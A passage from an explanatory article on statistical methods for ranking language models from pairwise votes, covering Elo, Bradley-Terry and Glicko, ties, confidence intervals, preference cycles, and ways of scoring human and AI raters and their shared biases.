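The Elo figures were averages over 1,000 reshuffles, so an unlucky order can't explain the result. More likely, the problem is the same as in the simulation with K = 1. Weak models start with the same rating as all the others, and until their ratings have fallen, beating them raises a model's rating too much. Liu and colleagues warn that a model could raise its rating by avoiding strong opponents. This is only one pair of models, though, and nobody knows for certain which was better. Over the whole dataset, the two methods predicted votes about equally well.

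### Elo, Bradley-Terry or Glicko

Glicko, a 1995 extension of Elo, stores a rating deviation alongside each competitor's rating to measure how uncertain that rating is. The deviation starts high and falls as the competitor plays more games. An uncertain rating moves further after each result, and a result against an opponent with an uncertain rating counts for less.

*Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) compared these methods and a fourth, based on Markov chains, on two sets of human votes. The Arena set had 244,978 votes on 57 models, but some models had fewer than 1,000 votes and others had 30,000. The SLAM set had 2,858 votes spread evenly over 11 models. The team checked how often each ranking kept the order of three models when the majority votes between them were consistent. They also fitted each method to three quarters of the votes and scored its predictions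 of the number of wins in the rest using F1, where 1 is perfect.

| | Elo | Bradley-Terry | Glicko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order kept, Arena | 68% | 77% | 57% |
| Order kept, SLAM | 53% | 57% | 53% |
| Prediction, Arena | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Prediction, SLAM | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.88 |

Elo predicted the Arena votes best, but Daynauth and colleagues advise against it because its results varied so much with K. They recommend Bradley-Terry for small, controlled studies and Glicko for large datasets in which some models have far more votes than others. With such uneven data, Bradley-Terry could make a new model with few votes look stronger than it is, according to the university's summary of the work (Michigan Engineering, 2025).

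One piece of their evidence that Elo is unstable is weaker than it sounds. Two separate averages over 10,000 reshuffles of the votes ranked a pair of SLAM models differently. But an average over that many reshuffles should be accurate to within about a point, so the two models were probably almost exactly level, and no method could have ranked them reliably.

Bradley-Terry's low score on the Arena votes is harder to explain. The fit reproduces each model's total score in the votes it uses, so it should do nearly as well on a random quarter of the same data. The team may have split the votes by date, or left ties out of the fit and then counted them in the test. *Polyrating* (2024), which describes another rating system for language models, conflicts with the case for Glicko by recommending against approximate methods built for millions of players whose strength changes over time.

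For models that don't change, the Bradley-Terry fit seems the better default, as long as the organiser also publishes the uncertainty in each rating, which deals with most of the worry about newcomers. Arena also weights each contest in inverse proportion to how often contests like it appear, so that heavily sampled models don't dominate the fit. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, this change in July 2025 made the uncertainty ranges wider. A fit can also include terms for known distortions. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from contests that it inserts into ordinary one-model chats. These voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena added a coefficient for each effect so that neither would distort the ratings.

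### What to do with ties

Suppose that out of 100 votes A wins 45, B wins 25 and 30 are ties. Arena's usual method counts a tie as half a win for each side, which gives A a score of 60% and a lead of 70 points. If the analyst throws the ties away, A has 45 wins out of 70 and leads by 102. A third option, Davidson's model from 1970, treats a tie as an outcome of its own. It sets the chances of a win, a tie and a loss in the proportions

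e^(d/2) : ν : e^(−d/2)

where d is the gap in strength and ν measures how readily raters call ties. For a single pair this also gives a lead of 102 points, because ν accounts for the ties.

Counting a tie as half a win for each model makes sense if a tie means the models are equally good. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) question that assumption in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*. They went through three sets of Arena votes in date order, in which 30% to 40% of the votes were ties, and predicted each result from the ratings up to that point. All four rating systems they tried predicted slightly better on average when ties left the ratings unchanged. The relative gain was 3.0% for Elo and 1.1% for a vote-by-vote version of Bradley-Terry. Leaving out the same number of votes at random made no difference.

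Ties were 37% more likely on the questions GPT-4.1 labeled easiest and 35% more likely on those it labeled most objective. The gap between two models' ratings had little effect on how often they tied. If someone asks for the capital of France, a strong model and a weak one will both say Paris, so the tie is little evidence of how good either model is.

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models, supports this reading. Raters called a tie in 44% of votes between two versions of the same model, compared with 35% for unrelated models. Pairs whose answers had similar wording also tied more often. So ties seem to depend more on how alike the two answers are than on how close the models' ratings are.

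It is less clear that an organiser should change the arithmetic. Tang and colleagues updated their ratings one vote at a time, so their gains may not carry over to a model fitted to all the votes at once. *Polyrating* found that Davidson's model and a similar one predicted Arena votes no better than counting a tie as half a win for each side. Bakshi and colleagues did get better predictions by letting the chance of a tie vary with the models and how closely related they were, but the leaderboard order barely changed.

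### Confidence intervals and overlapping ranks

A rating is an estimate from a limited number of votes, and the bootstrap is a simple way to measure its uncertainty. From N votes, the computer draws N at random, putting each one back before drawing the next. The new sample repeats some votes and leaves out about 37% of them. The computer fits the ratings to this sample, repeats this perhaps 1,000 times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. If A has won 64 of 100 votes against B, most bootstrap samples will have between 55 and 73 wins for A, so A's 100-point lead has an interval of roughly 35 to 173 points.

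Reshuffling keeps every vote exactly once, so it can't measure the uncertainty that comes from having a limited sample of votes. In Chatbot Arena's first months, LMSYS computed its intervals from 1,000 reshuffles. The paper *Chatbot Arena* explains that these intervals were too wide because they reflected how much sequential Elo ratings change with the order of the votes. Intervals can also be too narrow if they are based on the standard error of an average over reshuffles, which shrinks towards zero as the number of reshuffles grows, even with no new votes.

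Arena replaced the bootstrap in July 2025 with a formula that gives nearly the same intervals at a fraction of the computing cost. Next to each model's score it now shows a raw rank, which is the model's position by score alone, and a rank spread. Arena defines the best rank in the spread as one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above this model's interval. The worst rank is one plus the number of other models whose upper limit is above this model's lower limit. Here is how that works for four invented models:

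| Model | Score | 95% interval | Raw rank | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1,520 | 1,515 to 1,525 | 1 | 1 to 2 |
| Q | 1,512 | 1,507 to 1,517 | 2 | 1 to 3 |
| R | 1,508 | 1,504 to 1,512 | 3 | 2 to 3 |
| S | 1,496 | 1,491 to 1,501 | 4 | 4 |

Arena treats two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap, a cautious rule that can hide real differences. P and R count as tied because both could be second, although their intervals don't overlap. The intervals for P and Q do overlap, but P leads by 8 points, and the uncertainty in that difference is only about 7 points if their errors are independent (the square root of 5² + 5²). An interval on the difference, or the results of direct contests, is therefore a better way to compare two particular models.

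The intervals also account only for chance variation in which votes were collected. They would be just as narrow if every voter shared the same bias, and Daynauth and colleagues point out that the intervals don't guarantee how a model will perform against opponents it has not faced.

### When the votes form a cycle

In a variation of the three-model example, A still wins 7 of 10 against B and B wins 7 of 10 against C, but C now wins 7 of 10 against A. Each model has 10 wins out of 20, so the Bradley-Terry fit gives all three the same rating and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair. All three predictions are wrong by 20 percentage points. More votes would not help, because no set of ratings can put A above B, B above C and C above A.

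Statisticians call such a circular pattern intransitive. It can arise even if every rater is consistent. Suppose one rater ranks three models A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three raters then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that a single AI model's circular choices can arise in the same way, from several consistent orderings mixed together.

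*Beyond Arrow* (2026) replaced raters with measures such as accuracy, speed and output length, counting each measure as one voter between models on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. It found a cycle in 51 of the subjects. But it counted a subject if any three measures produced a cycle among any three models, so the result shows that cycles are easy to find, but not that they are common.

Human votes on AI models also contain cycles. In Arena's votes on questions about images, Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, which beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which beat Gemini 2.0 Flash (Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair, *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, 2026). Daynauth and colleagues counted 393 three-model cycles among the 29,260 possible trios of the 57 models in their Arena data, or about 1.3%, and 19 among the 165 trios in SLAM, or 11.5%. If coin flips decided every pair, a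 quarter of all trios would be cyclic. Some of the observed cycles must also be due to chance, particularly in SLAM, where each pair had only about 52 votes and close contests could easily have gone the other way.

AI judges also have circular preferences on individual questions. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) found cycles on 4% to 8% of prompts with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge and on 21% to 23% with the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, close to the rate expected from random choice. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports rates between 4.7% and 15.3% for three later judges on long answers. But when Xu and colleagues showed GPT-4-Turbo each pair in both orders and averaged the results over all prompts, its overall preferences between models contained no cycles.

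Bakshi and colleagues provide the best evidence that cycles matter little for a large leaderboard. They found that statistical models that can represent cycles predicted new Arena votes hardly any better than ordinary ratings did. They did find a milder failure of the one-number assumption. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, but their results against other models implied only 60.3%. The Elo gap was therefore 105 points instead of 73.

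When ties were left out, the gap between two versions of the same model in direct comparisons was on average 37% larger than their ratings implied. It was 26% larger for different sizes of one model and 12% larger for other models from the same company. When ties counted as half-wins, these figures fell to 19%, 10% and 6%. This is probably because related models give similar answers, so raters judge them on the few details that differ, and the better model usually gets those right. Unrelated models also differ in tone and layout, so the rater's personal taste matters more. A company that wants to know whether its new version beats the old one should therefore compare the two directly.

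### Alternatives to one number per model

One option is to look for a Condorcet winner, a model that beats every other model in direct contests. Gharat and colleagues found one in every dataset they examined, including those with cycles lower in the ranking. Bradley-Terry doesn't always rank the Condorcet winner first. If A beats both B and C 51% of the time, and B beats C 90% of the time, A is the Condorcet winner. But with 100 votes per pair, B has 139 wins to A's 102, so Bradley-Terry ranks B higher.

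If no model beats all the others, an organiser can publish a set of winners with a probability for each. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* explores this approach. A maximal lottery picks a model at random, with probabilities chosen so that the pick wins at least half the time on average against any fixed opponent. In the cycle with 70% win rates, it picks each model with probability one third.

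Less regular cycles give more surprising results. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. Bradley-Terry ranks A first because it beats B so often. The maximal lottery picks C two thirds of the time, and A and B one sixth each. A's large margin over B doesn't help it against C, which beats A and loses only narrowly to B. Adding an exact copy of a model splits that model's probability between the two copies and doesn't change the other models' probabilities.

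However, a small change in the mix of voters can change the lottery abruptly. In the paper's example, English voters prefer model 1 to models 2 and 3, and model 2 to model 3, while Spanish voters' preferences among the three form a cycle. If slightly more than half the weight is on the English group, the lottery always picks model 1. If it is slightly less than half, the lottery picks model 3 nearly half the time. The paper proposes robust lotteries, which maximise the win rate in whichever group is worst off. On Arena votes split by language, the ordinary lottery picked only Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust one divided its choice among four models from different companies. This is more useful to a service that can offer several models than to a customer who has to pick one.

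*Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) uses game theory to address a related problem. Someone could push a top-ranked rival model far down an Elo ranking by adding enough copies of questions it handles badly. The paper instead derives ratings from an equilibrium of a game in which the choice of questions is also strategic, and exact copies don't change these ratings. Without such copies, the resulting ranking nearly matched the Elo ranking, with a few models differing by one or two places.

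## Scoring the raters themselves

An ordinary Elo or Bradley-Terry calculation gives every vote the same weight, so a rater who checks both answers line by line counts as much as one who always picks the one on the left. If an organiser scores each rater, they can drop careless raters, give good ones more weight or decide whom to hire again.

Researchers have computed such scores in at least four ways, and a high score means something different in each:

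| Method | What the organiser needs | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Test the rater on gold comparisons | Pairs with a known better output | The rater's choices match the answer key |
| Compare raters' written work | Reviews or other texts by the raters | Readers prefer the rater's writing |
| Estimate how sharply the rater separates models | Ordinary votes from many raters | The rater's votes follow the consensus ranking closely |
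| Estimate how often the rater guesses | Ordinary votes from many raters | Few of the rater's votes look random |

### Gold comparisons as opponents

*Users prefer Jpegli over same-sized libjpeg-turbo or MozJPEG* (2024), a study of a new image encoder, used a simple form of gold comparison. Eighteen raters from an internal Google team decided which of two compressed images looked closer to an original. In some questions, one image was the original itself and the other a heavily degraded copy. Anyone who got several of these wrong received no more questions.

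Questions this easy catch people who aren't looking, but they can't separate a good rater from an excellent one, because both will get nearly all of them right. One solution is to rate the questions as well. The rater and the gold comparison become opponents, and the rater wins by answering correctly:

P(correct) = θ_rater / (θ_rater + θ_item)

Here θ_rater is the rater's strength and θ_item is the question's difficulty. This is the Bradley-Terry model with a question in place of one competitor, so raters and questions both get ratings on the Elo scale. Raters at 1,500 and 1,700 should answer a question rated 1,600 correctly 36% and 64% of the time, respectively. On a question rated 1,000, they should score 95% and 98%. Telling these two raters apart with reasonable confidence would take about 25 of the harder questions or about 200 of the easier ones.

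Rating the questions also allows a fair comparison between raters who saw different ones. Suppose Ann correctly answers 80% of a set of questions all rated 1,300, while Ben correctly answers 60% of a set all rated 1,600. Ben's rating is 1,670 and Ann's is 1,541, although Ann has the higher percentage.

*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu et al., 2026) applied this formula to 21 AI judges, and it would work the same way for people. The judges compared pairs of generated conversations about the same document. In each pair, one turn of one conversation contained a planted flaw, such as an invented answer or a needless refusal. A judge got credit only if it identified the better conversation, the turn with the flaw and which of seven types of flaw it was.

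This strict rule reduces the reward for luck. Someone who flips a coin gets half of all two-way comparisons right, and the formula counts those lucky answers the same as skilled ones. Someone who guesses both the conversation and the type of flaw is right only one time in 14, and must still choose the correct turn. The resulting ratings ran from 762 to 1,959, and refitting them to a random tenth of the results barely changed the order.

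Under this method, a question with a wrong answer key looks like a very hard one, because good raters fail it and its difficulty rating rises. When Tang and colleagues checked 120 pairs by hand, the ambiguous and mislabelled ones were mostly among those with the highest difficulty ratings. They removed the 17 faulty pairs and then the hardest 5% of the rest. The second cut probably also removed some sound questions that would have helped to separate the best judges. They had already dropped 118 pairs on which every judge gave the same verdict, because these can't show which judge is better. Of the 1,200 pairs they generated, 652 passed all the checks.

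### Rating what raters write

Some raters write an assessment as well as voting. A scientist who reviews a paper for a conference recommends whether to accept it and writes a page or two about its strengths and weaknesses. Other people, or an AI judge, can compare two such reviews and pick the better one. Elo's formula then converts these choices into ratings for the reviewers.

*ReviewerToo* (Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues, 2025) did this with human and AI reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference. An AI judge compared two anonymous reviews of the same paper on depth, balance, clarity, helpfulness and practical suggestions. Every reviewer type started at 1,000 points. K was 32 for a reviewer type's first 30 contests, 16 until it had completed 500, and 10 after that, so early results could move its rating quickly and later ones could not move it much.

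Sahu and colleagues also checked how often each reviewer's verdict matched the conference's decision to accept or reject the paper, using a sample of 1,963 papers:

| Reviewer | Elo rating of the written reviews | Verdicts that matched the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 540 | 83.9% |
| Top 1% of humans | 1,316 | 92.4% |
| AI told to act as an "empiricist" | 1,558 | 67.6% |
| AI with neutral instructions | 1,136 | 70.6% |
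| AI that combined all the AI reviews | 1,657 | 81.8% |

The combined AI system's Elo rating is 1,117 points above the average human's, which corresponds to an expected win rate of over 99%. Yet the average human's verdict matched the decision slightly more often. Similarly, of the two AI reviewers in the middle of the table, the one with the much higher rating was slightly less accurate. The tournament seems to have measured skill at writing reviews, which matters to an author who wants useful comments but is a poor predictor of how well a reviewer judges papers.

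Neither column is a perfect measure. Conferences use human reviews to make their decisions, so the human accuracy figures partly reflect the reviewers' influence. The Elo ratings reflect one AI judge's decisions about which reviews are better. Sahu and colleagues inspected 5% of these decisions and disagreed with fewer than 3% of those, but they were checking whether the judge had followed their criteria, and authors might have preferred different reviews.

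In a smaller study, *Soft Measures for Extracting Causal Collective Intelligence*, Berijanian, Dork and colleagues (2024) marked the causes and effects in 20 short passages, had AI models do the same, and then compared the annotations in pairs. Nobody judged their own work. Each passage had its own Elo tournament, so the ratings applied to individual annotations. Rating the people would have required a further step, such as averaging each person's results over the 20 passages.

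### How sharply a rater separates the models

Many projects have no answer key and no written work, only votes. *am-ELO* obtains rater scores from the votes themselves, using this version of the win-rate formula:

P(rater k prefers i to j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ_k(R_i − R_j)))

R_i and R_j are the ratings of the two models, and θ_k is the rater's discrimination, meaning how strongly that rater's choices respond to the gap between them. In Elo's formula every rater has the same value, ln 10/400, or about 0.0058 per point. With ratings on a smaller scale, the numbers are easier to read:

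| Rater score θ | Chance of picking the higher-rated model, gap of 1 | The same, gap of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 98% |
| 1 | 73% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 73% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| −1 | 27% | 12% |

A rater with a score of 0 picks at random, and one with a negative score tends to prefer the lower-rated model.

To estimate the scores, the computer starts with provisional values and adjusts each rater's score in proportion to the sum of

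(R_i − R_j)(W − P)

over that rater's votes, where W is 1 if the rater chose model i and 0 if not, and P is the predicted chance of that choice. Take a rater whose provisional score is 1. Choosing the better of two models that are 1 apart adds 0.27 to the sum, and choosing the worse one subtracts 0.73. Choosing the worse of two models that are 3 apart subtracts 2.86, so a surprising choice between very unequal models costs a rater much more. The models' ratings then change as well, and each vote's pull on them is proportional to the rater's score. The two kinds of adjustment repeat until the values stop changing.

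In these calculations, a ranking and its reverse fit the data equally well, because reversing the sign of every rating and every rater score leaves all the predictions unchanged. Liu and colleagues ran the fit from five random starting points without a safeguard against this, and the results were consistent with two rankings in one direction and three in the other. They solved the problem by requiring the rater scores to add up to 1. This assumes that most raters are doing the job properly, since the sum can only be positive if the raters who agree with the ranking outweigh those who oppose it.

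Only 42 of the 13,000 network addresses in the Chatbot Arena data had cast at least 50 votes, the minimum the method requires, so it could score just 0.3% of the voters. Those 42 had cast 4,321 of the roughly 33,000 votes, or about 103 each. The method is therefore easier to use for a company that hires a fixed team of raters than for a site that relies on occasional visitors.

The rater scores improved predictions slightly. Liu and colleagues measured this with AUC, the chance that a formula gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen win than to a randomly chosen loss, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. AUC rose from 0.749 with ordinary Elo to 0.758, with an uncertainty of about 0.007 in each figure. The improvement may have been small because the 42 raters were similar in quality, or because 103 votes were too few to measure their differences well.

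The scores did much better at finding simulated bad raters. Liu and colleagues altered the votes of up to half the raters by reversing their choices, turning them all into ties, scrambling them, or combining these changes. Nearly all the altered raters scored below zero. Treating everyone below zero as a bad rater gave an F1 of about 0.90, and raising the cut-off to 0.005 increased it to as much as 0.95. (The 42 scores add up to 1, so the average is 0.024.) Using rater scores also reduced the damage to the model ranking to about 30% of what it was without them, except when the altered votes were all ties, which hardly affected any ranking method.

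However, the scrambled raters were easier to catch than real guessers would be. The scrambling changed every win to a tie or a loss, so these raters tended to contradict their original choices. Someone who guesses picks the better model half the time and gets a score near zero, close to the scores of honest raters who find the models hard to tell apart.

### Guessers and contrarians

A rater with a low but positive discrimination score misses small differences but sees large ones. With θ = 0.5, the rater picks the better model 98% of the time once the gap reaches 8. An inattentive rater, by contrast, makes mistakes even on obvious pairs. Researchers who paid people online to label data worried about inattentive raters long before anyone ranked chatbots.

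In 2011, Raykar and Yu, in *Ranking annotators for crowdsourced labeling tasks*, proposed a score for people who answer yes-or-no questions about an item. Let α be the share of true yes items to which a rater says yes, and β the share of true no items to which the rater says no. The score is

S = (α + β − 1)²

The score is 1 for a perfect rater and 0 for a "spammer", whose answers don't depend on the item. Suppose 90% of a set of comments are toxic, and a rater labels every comment toxic without reading it. The labels are 90% accurate, but the score is 0 because the rater labels all the toxic comments correctly (α = 1) and all the others incorrectly (β = 0).

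Squaring the result also gives contrarians a high score. A rater who is right about 90% of both kinds of item scores 0.64, and so does one who is wrong about 90% of both. This makes sense if the organiser can detect the second rater and reverse their answers, which are then as informative as the first rater's.

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, brought this idea to pairwise comparisons with a method called Crowd-BT. Let p be the chance that item i beats item j under the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, and let η (the Greek letter eta) be the chance that a rater reports the true preference. Then

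P(rater prefers i) = ηp + (1 − η)(1 − p)

A perfect rater has η = 1, a spammer 0.5 and a contrarian 0. When η is 0.5, the formula gives 50% whatever the two items are, so a spammer's votes have no effect on the ranking. When η is 0, the formula reverses each vote. Chen and colleagues suggested starting every rater at η = 1, assuming that most raters are good. An organiser who doubts this can instead start each rater at their share of correct answers on a few gold comparisons.

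They also used the scores to decide which rater should see which pair next. Pairs whose order is already fairly certain are useful for testing new raters, and uncertain pairs are better left to raters who have done well. In their experiments, this method reached 90% of the best accuracy for 3% of the full labelling cost.

Google Research later released an Elo-based rater model, a program that implements a simplified version of Crowd-BT. The Challenge on Learned Image Compression (CLIC), a contest for AI systems that shrink image files, has used it to turn raters' choices into a ranking. The Jpegli study followed the same procedure.

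Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, describe a newer method, BBQ. It assumes that a rater makes a real judgement with probability q and otherwise flips a coin:

P(rater prefers i) = qp + (1 − q)/2

If an attentive rater would choose item i 80% of the time, a rater with q = 0.6 chooses it 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50% = 68% of the time. However large the gap between the two items, this rater's probability of choosing the better one never exceeds 80%, because 40% of the choices are coin flips.

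The formula looks different from Crowd-BT's but makes the same predictions when q = 2η − 1. A rater who reports the true preference 80% of the time in Crowd-BT corresponds to one in BBQ who judges 60% of the time and guesses the rest. For a rater who is equally accurate whichever output is better, Raykar and Yu's score is q², or 0.36 in this example. The main difference between the BBQ and Crowd-BT formulas is that q can't be negative, so BBQ can ignore a contrarian's votes but can't reverse them.

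The methods also differ in how they estimate the scores. BBQ starts with provisional values and calculates the probability that each vote was a real judgement. Suppose a rater with q = 0.6 sees a pair in which one item has an 80% chance of winning. If the rater chooses the favourite, the probability that the vote was a real judgement is 0.48/0.68, or 71%. If the rater chooses the other item, it is 0.12/0.32, or 38%. BBQ weights each vote by this probability when it updates the ranking. The rater's new q is the average of these probabilities across the rater's votes, with a small adjustment that keeps scores based on few votes from becoming extreme.

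Aczel and colleagues tested BBQ on choices between the outputs of 28 image-compression models. Some raters had passed checks of their colour vision, their sensitivity to contrast and their screens. The team drew 10,000 random samples of raters and counted how often each method put the same model first as the official CLIC 2024 leaderboard:

| Raters | BBQ | Crowd-BT (Google's program) | Bradley-Terry without rater scores |
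|---|---|---|---|
| Screened | 99.9% | 97.2% | 98.9% |
| All | 99.3% | 85.5% | 75.3% |
| Unscreened | 61.4% | 32.4% | 23.6% |

With unscreened raters, BBQ found the top model 61% of the time, compared with 32% and 24% for the others. It helped little with screened raters, as one would expect when everyone is competent. It also helped little with the votes in Prolific's HUMAINE study, where it found the top model 98.5% of the time, compared with 97.4% for the version without rater scores. Screening the raters raised that version's success rate from 24% to 99%, whereas switching to BBQ with unscreened raters raised it only to 61%. An organiser who can test raters beforehand should probably do that first.

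The advantage was also limited to the top place. Across the whole ranking, the three methods agreed with the official order almost equally well, even with unscreened raters. The comparison with Crowd-BT is weaker evidence than it looks, because it used Google's simplified program and the crowdsourced raters each made fewer than 40 comparisons. Aczel and Theis worked for Mabyduck, a company that sells this kind of rater evaluation and paid for the image study.

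### When the majority is wrong

Scoring raters by their votes works well if their mistakes are independent. If five such raters each pick the better answer 70% of the time, the majority is right 84% of the time, so agreeing with it is decent evidence of good judgement.

Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees*, proved that when raters differ in reliability, estimating those differences gives a more precise ranking than treating all raters alike, at least with many votes. The proof assumes that the judgements are independent and that the items have one true order, so raters may differ in skill but not in what they value. That may be nearly true of couriers judging which delivery routes are hardest, one of the paper's examples, but it often isn't true of people comparing AI answers, because they may want different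 things from an answer.

Suppose ten raters each cast the same number of votes comparing two models, Wordy and Exact. Wordy writes long answers with frequent mistakes, and Exact writes short, correct ones. Six raters favor longer answers and choose Wordy 80% of the time. The other four check the facts and choose Exact 80% of the time.

Wordy wins 56% of the votes, so an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit puts it 42 Elo points ahead. The formula in *am-ELO* gives each of the six raters a score of 0.5 and each of the four fact-checkers a score of −0.5. Liu and colleagues recommend warning or excluding raters with negative scores. If the organiser excludes the four, Wordy's lead grows to 241 points. BBQ would give the fact-checkers, who are the most careful raters in the group, a q close to zero and so treat their votes as essentially random.

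The opposite ranking, with Exact ahead and the sign of every rater's score reversed, would fit these votes equally well. Wordy comes first only because the rater scores have to add up to a positive number and six of the ten raters favored it. More votes from the same ten people would make the estimate more precise but no more accurate.

A real case would be harder to notice, because long answers are often accurate too. Suppose the longer answer is the less accurate one in only 30% of pairs, and all ten raters follow their own criterion 80% of the time. The six raters in the majority then choose the majority's favourite 80% of the time, and the fact-checkers choose it 62% of the time. A rater who judged like the majority 40% of the time and guessed the rest of the time would also choose it 62% of the time. The fact-checkers would therefore look slightly careless rather than contrarian, and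 an organiser might drop them without investigating.

Developers of these methods acknowledge the limitation. Liu and colleagues write that their scores mainly capture how well a rater discriminates and how consistent the rater is with others. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, use the same kind of parameter for AI judges and describe it as discrimination relative to the estimated ranking, "not as a measure of objective correctness". In Aczel and colleagues' image study, raters who agreed more with the final ranking tended to have higher values of q. The correlation was 0.55 among the screened raters and 0.72 in the unfiltered set.

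In the image study, agreement was probably a fair guide to rater quality. The unscreened group did worse at identifying the model that led a separate leaderboard, which suggests that many of its low scorers were making mistakes. The organisers also asked a fairly narrow question, whereas careful people have much more room to disagree when they vote on which of two replies is better overall.

Paying raters by their scores would make conformity worse. Liu and colleagues suggest that a platform could reward raters in proportion to their scores, since a high score means that a rater agrees more with the overall ranking. But a rater who knew this would earn the most by predicting what the others will choose and choosing the same. A fact-checker who noticed that the others liked long answers could earn more by choosing long answers too.

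### What gold comparisons, repeats and topics can add

Gold comparisons provide a standard that doesn't depend on the other raters. In the example, the organiser could write pairs in which the longer answer contains a known error. The fact-checkers would get 80% of these right and the raters who reward length only 20%, which would reverse their ranking.

The choice of gold comparisons matters, though. If length and accuracy conflicted in only 30% of the gold pairs, as in the ordinary ones, the raters who reward length would get 62% right and look a little weak, for no obvious reason. An organiser who suspects a particular bias should include enough pairs in which that bias leads to the wrong answer. The organiser should also be careful about reversing the votes of raters who fail these pairs. They are mostly right when length and accuracy don't conflict, so reversing all their votes would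 introduce new errors.

Showing raters the same pair twice, with the answers on opposite sides the second time, tests something else. It reveals whether a rater has a stable opinion, whatever that opinion is. Suppose the two choices are independent, so that nobody simply remembers the first one:

| Rater | Agrees with the majority's favourite | Makes the same choice twice | Correct on gold pairs where the longer answer is wrong |
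|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards length | 80% | 68% | 20% |
| Checks facts | 62% | 68% | 80% |
| Judges like the majority 40% of the time, otherwise guesses | 62% | 53% | 38% |
| Always clicks on the left | 50% | 0% | 50% |

Repeated pairs can distinguish a rater who checks facts from one who often guesses, which agreement with the majority can't do. Distinguishing a rater who checks facts from one who rewards length takes gold comparisons, since both raters are equally consistent. Repeated pairs need no answer key, so they also work for a letter of condolence, where nobody can say for certain which version is correct. Berijanian and colleagues included overlapping comparisons in their tournaments to check raters' agreement with themselves and with each other.

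An organiser without an expert can try to build gold comparisons from the votes. Chen and colleagues suggest treating a pair as gold if more than ten raters have judged it and at least 90% of them agree. This is a reasonable way to catch raters who click at random, but it can also make a widespread bias count as the correct answer. If 95% of raters rewarded length, for example, the few who checked facts would be scored as unreliable.

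Gold comparisons made in other ways can also carry their maker's bias. In *RankJudge*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote and checked the test conversations, and it also took the test, coming second of 21 AI judges. Tang and colleagues then had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 write a new set from the same kind of source documents, with the rest of the procedure unchanged. GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. The other 19 judges stayed in almost the same order, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came first both times.

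The second set had only 107 usable pairs, so some of this movement could be luck. But luck should have changed the other judges' order too, and the two that moved most were the two that had written the tests. People who write gold comparisons may give a similar advantage to raters who share their training or taste. Collecting pairs from several independent writers and comparing the raters' order on each writer's pairs would show how large the advantage is.

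A single score can also hide differences between subjects. Suppose a nurse picks the better answer on 90% of medical questions and 60% of legal ones, while another rater does so on 75% of both. If each rater votes equally often on the two subjects, both average 75%, but the nurse's medical votes deserve more weight than the other rater's, and the nurse's legal votes deserve less. Xu and colleagues list this as a limitation of their own method, which gives each AI judge a single score across all subjects.

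*RankJudge* rates judges separately on machine learning, medicine and finance. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 ranked tenth on machine learning and fifth on finance, but each of its ratings was uncertain by about 90 to 100 points in either direction, so the difference may not be real. The order of the judges was broadly similar across the three subjects.

The same problem is worse for people, who judge fewer pairs. If one of the 42 raters in the *am-ELO* data had spread about 100 votes evenly over five subjects, each subject would have had about 20. With 20 gold comparisons, a rater who is right 70% of the time could easily score anywhere from 50% to 90%. To allow for small samples, Raykar and Yu ranked raters by the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for their score, so that nobody could reach the top through a few lucky answers. But under this rule even a good new specialist ranks low at first,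 so an organiser who chooses raters this way should send newcomers some gold comparisons in their own subject before deciding.

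## Biases that raters share

A shared bias is an error that most raters make in the same direction, such as favouring long answers or trusting a confident tone. Dropping careless raters makes a ranking less noisy, but careful raters can share a bias too. Collecting more votes doesn't remove the bias, and scoring raters can make it worse by rewarding agreement with a biased majority.

### Why more votes don't help

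Suppose raters who ignored length would put model A 20 Elo points ahead of model B. B writes longer answers, and real raters like long answers enough to give it an extra 40 points. B then leads by 20 points on average, and the 95% interval closes in on that figure as the votes accumulate:

| Votes | B's average lead | Typical 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | −48 to 88 |
| 1,000 | 20 | −2 to 42 |
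| 10,000 | 20 | 13 to 27 |
| 100,000 | 20 | 18 to 22 |

The correct value for B's lead is −20. The interval from 100 votes usually includes it, but the interval from 10,000 votes almost never does. In this example, the average squared error in B's lead is roughly

40² + 348²/N

where N is the number of votes. The first term comes from the bias and stays the same however many people vote. The second comes from chance and shrinks as N grows. They are equal at about 76 votes, so in any study larger than that, most of the error comes from the bias.

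A shared bias distorts a ranking only if the models differ in the feature that raters like. If raters prefer longer answers but models A and B write equally long ones, that preference won't affect how the two rank against each other.

### Length and formatting

Anyone can see at a glance which of two answers is longer, but checking the facts takes time. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) argue in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* that raters look for such shortcuts and so tend to judge by surface features.

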